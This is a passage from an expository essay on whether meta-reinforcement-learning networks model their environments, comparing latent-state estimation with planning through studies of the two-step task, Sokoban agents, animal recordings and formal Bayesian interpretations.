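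The comparison distinguishes two ways of learning about the second-stage states, but it doesn't show whether an agent looks ahead. A planner could use the latent-state agent's belief in place of the separate values. That planner would expect the same 0.62 at S2 and 0.38 at S3 in the last row as the latent-state agent, and would also prefer a1.

Akam and colleagues thought that people in ordinary experiments were unlikely to use a latent-state strategy, because they do only about 200 trials and have the task explained to them. The regularity behind the strategy becomes apparent only after the good state has changed several times. Akam and colleagues were more concerned about animals, which often train for much longer. By the same reasoning, a trained network is even more likely to use the strategy.

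### Prediction errors in a follow-up experiment

Wang and Kurth-Nelson returned to the task in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They used transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, kept the reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and gave the good state a 2.5% chance of changing on each trial. They trained an LSTM for 10,000 runs of 100 trials and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

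Because the good state can now change, the estimator needs one number from the transition function, the 2.5% probability of a change. Without it, an agent that had seen eight outcomes in favour of S2 would need eight against it to return to even odds. When the estimator allows for changes, its belief never rises above about 97%. One contrary outcome then lowers the belief to 78%, and a second lowers it to 29%, so the agent switches. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the first-stage actions cancel, as they did in the earlier version.

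The network again showed the model-based pattern. The researchers also measured how outcomes up to five trials back affected its choices, and found that their influence lasted several trials. This lasting influence rules out the reward-as-cue strategy, but not the latent-state strategy.

The network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and what happened next, also looked model-based. Prediction errors from a model-based planner explained 89% of their variance, and those from a model-free algorithm explained practically nothing more. Daw and colleagues had already found that activity in the human ventral striatum, a brain region associated with model-free learning, partly reflected model-based prediction errors.

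Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave this planner an exact belief about which state was good, in place of separate values for S2 and S3, because the usual learning rule isn't optimal in this task. Their comparison agent was therefore a latent-state estimator with a look-ahead step added, and a match with it is evidence for the estimator at least as much as for the look-ahead.

A value layer whose only input is the belief could produce the same errors. Suppose the belief assigns a 90% probability to S2 being good, and the network chooses a1. Ignoring discounting beyond the current trial, the expected reward should be about 0.69. It rises to 0.82 if the network reaches S2, an error of 0.13, and falls to 0.18 if it reaches S3, an error of −0.51. These errors depend on the transition because 0.69 is an average over the two destinations. The network can learn that average from the rewards that followed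 similar beliefs in training, without predicting either destination when it chooses.

### Which strategy trained networks learn

Ji-An and Mattar (2022) tested the alternatives in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted four families of models to the networks' action probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fit best overall, as expected from Akam and colleagues' simulations. But trial by trial, the networks' choice probabilities were consistent with the latent-state predictions but not the model-based ones. With more training, the networks came closer to the latent-state account.

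The networks' activity formed separate groups according to the last second-stage state and whether there had been a reward. Within each group, the points lay along a curve, and their position on it corresponded roughly to the probability of choosing each action. The activity thus recorded the last outcome as well as something close to the belief. Ji-An and Mattar call this an augmented latent-state representation.

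In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) mainly fit very small networks to the choices of animals and people, but they also applied the same analysis to meta-RL agents. The agents were 48-unit LSTMs, trained with five random seeds on a version of the two-step task in which the transition and reward probabilities were all 0.8 or 0.2 and the good state had a 2.5% chance of changing on each trial. They earned an average reward of 0.64 per trial. An oracle that always knew the better action would earn 0.68, and random choice would earn 0.50, so the agents must have chosen the better action on nearly 90% of trials.

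For each trial, Ji-An and colleagues calculated the agent's preference as the log odds of choosing one action over the other. They then plotted the change in this preference after each kind of outcome against its value beforehand. The plot shows which learning rule the agent follows. For example, an agent that stores separate values produces different curves from one that updates a single belief.

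The meta-RL agents' curves resembled those of a Bayesian agent with a single belief about which state was good, but not those of two model-based agents that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to the same behaviour. One model-based agent had separate values for the two states, like the agent in the table. The other had a single variable, so raising the value of one state lowered the value of the other by the same amount.

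Like the Bayesian agent, the single-variable agent revises its estimates of both states at once, but it learns something different when there is no reward. An unrewarded visit to S2 moves its preference towards indifference, and further unrewarded visits never make it prefer S3. The Bayesian agent treats no reward at S2 as evidence that S3 is good, just as it would treat a reward at S3, and enough unrewarded visits will reverse its preference. The network's resemblance to the Bayesian agent therefore indicates that it had learned how the two states' rewards were related and what the absence of a reward meant.

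The trained networks matched the Bayesian agent closely but not exactly. In the agent, a given preference and outcome always lead to the same change, but in the networks they led to a range of changes, which appeared in the plots as several parallel curves. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this to traces of the input history that distort the inference. Mikulik and colleagues had found similar traces in LSTMs trained on bandits. Before training converged, the networks' dynamics did not closely match any of the standard models.

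The networks also differed from animals on the same task. Ji-An and colleagues fitted small networks to the choices of four rats and found that a reward after a rare transition tended to leave the rats indifferent between the two actions. A Bayesian agent would treat that reward as evidence about the second-stage state and give it the same weight as a reward after a common transition. Rats and trained networks can therefore both show the model-based pattern in their stay probabilities while learning from outcomes differently.

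These results support Alver and Precup's view that the network tracks a belief more strongly than their suggestion that this belief must draw on a model of the transitions. The experiments all kept the first-stage transition probabilities fixed, so the estimator never needed them. Ji-An and colleagues studied the version with reversing transitions, but in 17 mice rather than meta-RL agents. Training an RL² network on that version would be a more direct test, because the network could earn close to the maximum reward only if its activity tracked which action currently led to which second-stage state.

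The fits also do not show whether the networks look ahead. Both model-based agents in the 2025 comparison learned state values by gradual adjustment, and neither started from an exact belief. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's planner did start from an exact belief, but with fixed transitions its preferred action always matches the fixed rule's. Akam and colleagues reserve the term "model-based" for agents that use a model to predict the state that follows an action, which their latent-state agent does not do. They still call its representation of the hidden state "a form of world model", because it lets the agent approximate the results of planning without the computation needed to simulate each action's consequences.

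## State estimation, planning and what counts as having a model

The claim that a trained RL² agent must implicitly model P, O and R could mean three quite different things:

- **The model is recoverable.** Someone who can probe the network's update rule can work out the functions from it, as the engineer did with the sealed estimator.
- **The model is in use.** Some part of the network encodes the functions, and changing that part would change the network's behaviour to match.
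- **The model supports simulation.** The network can apply the functions to actions it has not taken, predict what would follow, and choose between the actions on that basis.

A lookup table can contain a recoverable model that is not in use in this sense. Suppose a table lists every correct belief update for the Tiger problem. The 85% accuracy of the agent's hearing can be worked out from the entries, but no part of the table stores that number, so making the table assume 70% would mean rewriting all of it. In the networks that Schwarcz and colleagues trained, one direction of the activity tracked the reliability of the signal. If shifting the activity along that direction changed how long the network waited, its model of O would be in use, but their evidence came only from reading the activity.

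### Estimating the present and predicting the future

A state estimator works out where things stand from what has already happened. A planner has to ask what would happen next under each action. In a partially observed task, it values an action a at a belief b by

Q(b,a) = ρ(b,a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o|b,a) V(b′)

where ρ is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, b′ is the belief the agent would hold after taking a and observing o, and V(b′) is the most it could expect to earn from there.

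Suppose the agent in the standard Tiger problem has a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and two decisions left. If it listens, it has a 74.5% chance of hearing another growl on the left, which would raise its belief to 0.97 and make opening the right-hand door worth about 6.7. It has a 25.5% chance of hearing a growl on the right, which would return its belief to 0.50 and make listening again, for −1, the best last action. Without discounting, listening first is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.7. Opening the right-hand door at once is worth −7.5 over the two steps.

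The estimator updates the belief once per step, using the growl the agent heard, while the planner computes in advance an update for every observation that might follow every action. An agent with a good estimator already has much of what planning requires, but it also needs a way to feed itself imaginary actions and observations and compare the results. A policy trained on reward needs neither, because it can learn from experience that listening is worthwhile at a belief of 0.85.

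State estimation therefore gives an agent at most a model that is recoverable and in use. It often gives less, because anything that is the same for all hidden states cancels out of the update.

### Testing for look-ahead in behaviour

Outcome devaluation has long been the standard test for look-ahead in animals, as Akam and colleagues explain. Experimenters train an animal to press two levers, each for a different flavour of pellet. They then make one flavour unattractive by pairing it with illness in another setting. When they offer the levers again, they deliver no pellets, so the animal can't learn anything new from the results. An animal that predicts what each lever delivers will avoid the lever for the devalued flavour, while one that relies on stored values will treat the levers alike. Animals pass the test early in training but can fail it after enough practice under the right conditions.

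An RL² agent is harder to test in this way. With its weights frozen, it can learn that an outcome has lost its value only through its inputs. In the two-step task, an experimenter could put the network directly into S2 and give it no reward. The network should then become less likely to choose a1, but so would an agent with the latent-state strategy, which treats a missing reward at S2 as evidence that S3 is good. If training included many such changes of value, the network could also have learned a rule for responding to them. The test is informative only if training included no changes of that kind, and then a failure is hard to interpret, because networks often behave badly in unfamiliar conditions for other reasons.

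If the transitions change without warning, a network that follows a learned rule will go to the wrong state, but so will a planner whose model is out of date. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could let the agent see where its actions now lead while withholding rewards, and then check its next choice. A planner that updates its model should switch immediately.

### Two-step tasks in mice and monkeys

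Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, gave mice a two-step task with reversing transitions. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which lit a port on the left or right with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The lit port then gave water with some probability. The reward and transition probabilities changed independently, in blocks that averaged 64 trials.

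The 17 mice adjusted to both kinds of change, and somewhat faster to reversed transitions (a time constant of 17.6 trials) than to reversed rewards (22.7 trials). Mice behaved radically differently in a version of the task with fixed transitions, which suggests that they used different strategies in the two versions. The experiments on meta-RL networks in the two-step task all used fixed transitions, so those networks might not have handled reversals as the mice did.

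Akam and colleagues introduced the reversals to rule out habit-like strategies. The reversals rule out any rule that permanently ties a reward in the left port to a poke in the top one, but an agent could still track both which port is good and which poke leads there, and apply a learned rule to the combination. The model that best fitted the mice's choices mixed model-based and model-free control, and needed forgetting and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

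The researchers also recorded 2,385 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in four of the mice. Rewards and transitions changed independently, so the researchers could distinguish a prediction of the next state from a prediction of reward. The neurons' activity predicted which state the chosen action would lead to, not just whether the result would be good. Using optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, the researchers found that the mice needed this region to update model-based strategies, but not to simply repeat rewarded actions.

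This is good evidence that the mice used a model of the transitions. It's weaker evidence of simulation, because a state estimator also predicts the next state once the agent has chosen an action, then compares the prediction with what it observes. To show that the mice planned, researchers would have to record predictions for both pokes before the choice and show that changing one of them changes which port the mouse picks.

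*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports single-neuron recordings from two macaques performing a version of the task closer to the original human one. Some neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex encoded whether a transition was common or rare. Others encoded the model-based values of the first-stage options, starting 280 milliseconds before the options appeared. In the caudate, a deeper region, estimates of the options' values flipped after a rare transition.

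The outcomes in the monkeys' task changed independently, so the animals couldn't rely on one second-stage state being good whenever the other was bad. Simulated planners also earned more in this task than simulated model-free agents (1.30 versus 1.24 units per trial). But the transitions never changed, so a monkey could have learned a permanent link between the value of each second-stage state and a first-stage choice. Its neurons would then have encoded much the same values without any look-ahead.

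### Planning in Sokoban agents

Evidence of planning is more direct in artificial agents, because researchers can edit what appears to be a plan and watch the result. The best-studied case is the puzzle game Sokoban. In the version used here, the agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

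In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent they trained on such puzzles with a model-free algorithm. The agent is a recurrent network whose units are laid out like the board, and it updates its activity several times before each move. DRC agents rivalled systems designed for planning and did better with extra time to compute, but a large collection of learned heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

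*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of one of these agents. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Under this definition, an agent can plan without a separate component that models the environment.

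For each square, one trained linear readout predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each readout used only the 32 activity values at the matching position in a layer, but did far better than the same kind of readout trained on the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

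If these routes were plans, they should have improved when the agent had more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, and the decoded routes became steadily better predictions of its later actions. In some examples the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one, or sent a box to a different target. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are suggestive rather than conclusive.

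The researchers then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the readout's direction for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the activity at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size.

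| Layer changed | Agent's route: readout directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: readout directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan therefore helps control the agent's behaviour many steps later. The belief-decoding studies lacked this kind of result, and in *Pretty Linear Liars* accurate readouts could not steer the network. The plan readouts also became accurate at about the stage of training when the agent began to solve more levels if given time to think.

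So a model-free algorithm can produce a recurrent agent that plans. The planning can't be a by-product of state estimation, contrary to what Alver and Precup's argument would suggest, because Sokoban leaves almost nothing to estimate. The agent sees the whole board, and every move is deterministic. Planning therefore doesn't require estimating a hidden state, and the network in the two-step task could estimate the hidden state without planning.

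The game and the network also make planning unusually easy to learn, because careless moves have serious consequences and the network's grid of units suits the game's grid of squares. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents without the extra updates, in a simplified Pac-Man, and in a network with no recurrence, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The agent extends several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so it does not seem to step through one imagined future at a time. Nobody has yet extracted a transition function from the agent, whatever it has learned about how boxes move.

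### Learning when to consult a simulator

An RL²-style network can also learn to use a simulator that its designers supply. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on reward, with its last action and reward as inputs. Besides ordinary actions, the network could take "mental" actions, which left the environment unchanged and sent a query to a separate module. The module could represent a memory or a simulation of a future action, and its output became part of the network's next input. Each query carried a small penalty, so the network had to learn which queries to send and when to stop.

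In one task, the network chose between two or three snacks, and each query returned a noisy sample of one snack's value. The network learned to sample the options it was least certain about and, when there were three, to stop sampling the worst one, as people do. Linear readouts of the network's activity recovered the mean and precision of the exact belief about each snack almost perfectly. The activity also changed less with each new sample, as expected if the network was keeping a running average. In planning tasks, the network learned a strategy resembling best-first search, which keeps extending whichever path looks most promising, and it reproduced patterns in people's eye movements.

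This turns deliberation into another partially observed task. The hidden state includes the values of the options, and the answer to a query is an observation. The network estimates those values and decides which query to make, but the module runs the simulations. Chen and colleagues therefore show that reward can teach a recurrent network to use a model for simulation, but not that the network would build one.

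### Interpreting a machine as a Bayesian reasoner

Even if a network only estimates and never plans, one can still ask whether its activity amounts to a belief in anything like the ordinary sense. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a formal condition for describing a physical system in this way. They start with a machine, which has internal states and a rule for updating them when an input arrives. An observer then adds an interpretation with two parts:

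- a model of how some hidden state changes and produces the machine's inputs;
- a map ψ, which assigns each internal state y a probability distribution over the hidden states.

If the machine is deterministic and u(y,s) is its new state after input s, the interpretation is consistent when

ψ(u(y,s)) = the result of updating ψ(y) on s by Bayes' rule

for every input that ψ(y) and the model treat as possible. Updating the machine and then reading off the belief must give the same result as reading off the belief and then updating it. State machine simulation has the same requirement for internal states, with an exact Bayesian agent as the second machine. Here, though, the observer is free to choose the model, and the machine's outputs don't matter.

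The actual environment does not determine which model a machine has. A machine can reason consistently with a false model, as the Tiger agent with the wrong hearing accuracy does.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. The counter for the standard Tiger problem works in this way. If it stands at n, meaning n more growls from the left than from the right, and the hearing accuracy is q, the belief that the tiger is on the left is

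qⁿ / (qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ)

For any accuracy q, another growl on the left multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), as Bayes' rule requires. So a count of 2 can stand for a belief of 0.84, 0.97 or 0.9999, depending on whether the observer chooses an accuracy of 70%, 85% or 99%, and nothing in the counter determines which accuracy is correct. The engineer could recover the accuracy from the sealed estimator only because its beliefs were already labelled as probabilities.

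### Why the condition is too easy to satisfy

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, with a model that leaves nothing to infer. Virgo and colleagues show that a finite machine can have a more interesting one only if some moves between its internal states are impossible for a given input. This condition excludes many noisy machines but not a recurrent network with frozen weights, because the same state and input always lead to the same new state.

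The objection is stronger for a large untrained network. Suppose its random weights give every history of inputs its own internal state. An observer can then take any model that produces the same kinds of input, calculate the correct belief after each history, and assign that belief to the corresponding state, which gives an interpretation that is consistent for every history. By this standard, the network counts as a perfect Bayesian reasoner about the tiger, and about any other hidden process the observer chooses, although it has learned nothing.

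Adding a goal doesn't remove the problem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result about machines that act. An observer chooses a set of good situations, each combining a state of the agent with a state of the environment. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty group of those situations is closed, meaning the system never leaves the group once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can then treat the environment states that occur with it in that group as the ones the agent considers possible.

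The theorem shows that an agent is a good regulator if and only if these attributed beliefs update consistently and always imply that the goal is satisfied. Consistent updating allows the agent to forget, because after an observation the attributed set may include more possibilities than necessary, as long as it includes every one that the evidence allows. The proof covers deterministic systems and represents beliefs as sets of possibilities, without probabilities.

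The crying-baby task shows how little this can require. Feeding always leaves the baby sated, so a carer who feeds it at every step, whether or not it cries, keeps it sated. If the goal is a sated baby, the carer is a good regulator, and an observer can say that the carer always believes, correctly, that the baby is sated. But the carer has only one internal state and would act the same if it couldn't hear the baby.

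Virgo and colleagues accept such cases and use a doorstop as their own example. They contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue and whose success depends on those changes. They think the theorem is right to cover both, because a good regulator may have a trivial model. They don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is. They also hold that an interpretation belongs to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make it possible are real.

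Calling an RL² network's activity a belief in this formal sense therefore adds little. The measurements inside trained networks are more informative, because the researchers fixed the task and its correct beliefs in advance, then tested whether a simple readout or a mapping of limited size could recover those beliefs from the network's activity.

### Guiding action and being wrong

Most philosophical accounts distinguish beliefs from other representations partly by the role beliefs play in deciding how to act. This criterion excludes the untrained network, whose activity may contain the evidence for a belief but doesn't lead to sensible choices. It also excludes some information in trained networks. For example, Li, Zheng and colleagues could still decode part of the belief state from transformers whose decisions had largely stopped depending on that part.

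An agent's actions can also help determine what its beliefs represent. If the Tiger counter opens a door when one side is two growls ahead, its choice fits a hearing accuracy of 85%. It doesn't fit an accuracy of 65%, because the best plan would then be to wait for a lead of five. This inference assumes that we know the rewards. An agent with poorer hearing and a smaller penalty for opening the tiger's door might also act at a lead of two, so its choices constrain its beliefs and goals only in combination.

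Some philosophers set a stronger requirement. Susan Hurley required an agent's actions to depend on rational relations between what it perceives and what it intends, not on fixed links between stimulus and response. Research on animals similarly distinguishes habits from goal-directed behaviour, in which an animal separately learns what an outcome is worth and which actions lead to it, then combines the two. Combining them requires the kind of model that supports simulation. An RL² network in the two-step task meets the weaker requirement, because its estimate of the good state guides its choice, but nobody has shown that it meets the stronger one. If it suddenly had to reach the bad state instead, the estimate would still be useful, but its learned rule would lead it to the wrong one.

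A belief must also be capable of being false. The robot from the earlier example trained where half the floors were firm and now works where 90% are. After one failed move, its activity corresponds to a probability of 0.17 that the floor is firm, when the correct figure is 0.64. The robot seems mistaken, but an observer who can choose any consistent interpretation could say that its activity represents a correct belief about the floors it trained on.

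To call the robot wrong, we need some reason to say that its activity is about the floor it is on now. Virgo and colleagues allow for this, since a designer's intention or a history of natural selection might single out one interpretation. Training on reward could do the same. Because training shaped the robot's weights so that this activity would lead to the detour when the current floor was probably slippery, it makes sense to judge the activity by whether the current floor is slippery.

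However, training determines what the robot's activity represents only as far as reward depends on it. To choose between the shortcut and the detour, the robot only needs its activity to differ between successes and failures. If the activity does no more than that, there may be no fact about whether it represents a belief of 0.64 or 0.99 after a success. We could still reasonably say that the robot takes the floor to be firm, and that it can be wrong about this.

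### Models of how outputs affect inputs

Researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious face a similar question about what a network has learned. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reprints a list of possible indicators of consciousness that Butlin, Long and colleagues drew from scientific theories in 2023. One indicator, embodiment, requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use this model in perception or control. The model must include some systematic effects, such as how turning one's head changes what one sees.

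In a partially observed task, such a model combines parts of P and O, because it predicts what the agent will observe after an action. Butlin, Long and colleagues have in mind uses such as distinguishing changes that the agent caused from other changes, or tracking the position of a limb as it moves. One of their examples is a system that uses a Kalman filter to combine the predicted effects of its movements with delayed sensory input. Planning with such a model is not enough, since they treat the Go program AlphaGo as an agent without a body even though it planned with a model of this general form. The indicator is thus closer to state estimation than to look-ahead.

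They also warn that a system's architecture, training and behaviour may not reveal whether it has the property. A recurrent network might learn by reinforcement to control a virtual body, yet not rely on a model of how its outputs affect its inputs. Researchers would have to examine its internal activity to find out. Alver and Precup's argument similarly leaves open whether an agent that behaves successfully has a model of P, O and R.

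One of their case studies is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), a memory-based meta-RL system that controls an avatar in a simulated 3D world. By training on a very wide range of tasks, it learned to adapt to new ones without changing its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its design. A transformer processes the agent's recent experience, and its output goes to a policy, a value estimate and an LSTM that learns to make predictions. The team used a transformer as the memory because recurrent networks failed to adapt in these tasks.

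Butlin, Long and colleagues compared AdA with two other systems, a language model connected to a robot and a virtual rodent controlled by an LSTM. They suggest that AdA may be the most likely of the three to count as embodied by their standard, because its training includes an explicit objective to predict from past sequences of inputs and outputs. They don't conclude that AdA is embodied, and they question whether its environment makes the kinds of demands that seem to have led animals to model themselves. AdA's design is another reason for doubt. By their description, its LSTM predicts future actions, values and rewards, but not what the avatar will see. The policy also receives the transformer's output directly, so we can't infer from these predictions that AdA's actions depend on them.

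Having the property would not show that a system was conscious either. Butlin, Long and colleagues say the indicators make a system a better candidate for consciousness, but do not claim that any of them is necessary or that the whole list is sufficient. Their 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, also uses indicators to inform how confident one should be that a particular system is conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that we should remain agnostic even about an AI system that had every property on the 2023 list, if it worked on the same principles as current AI.
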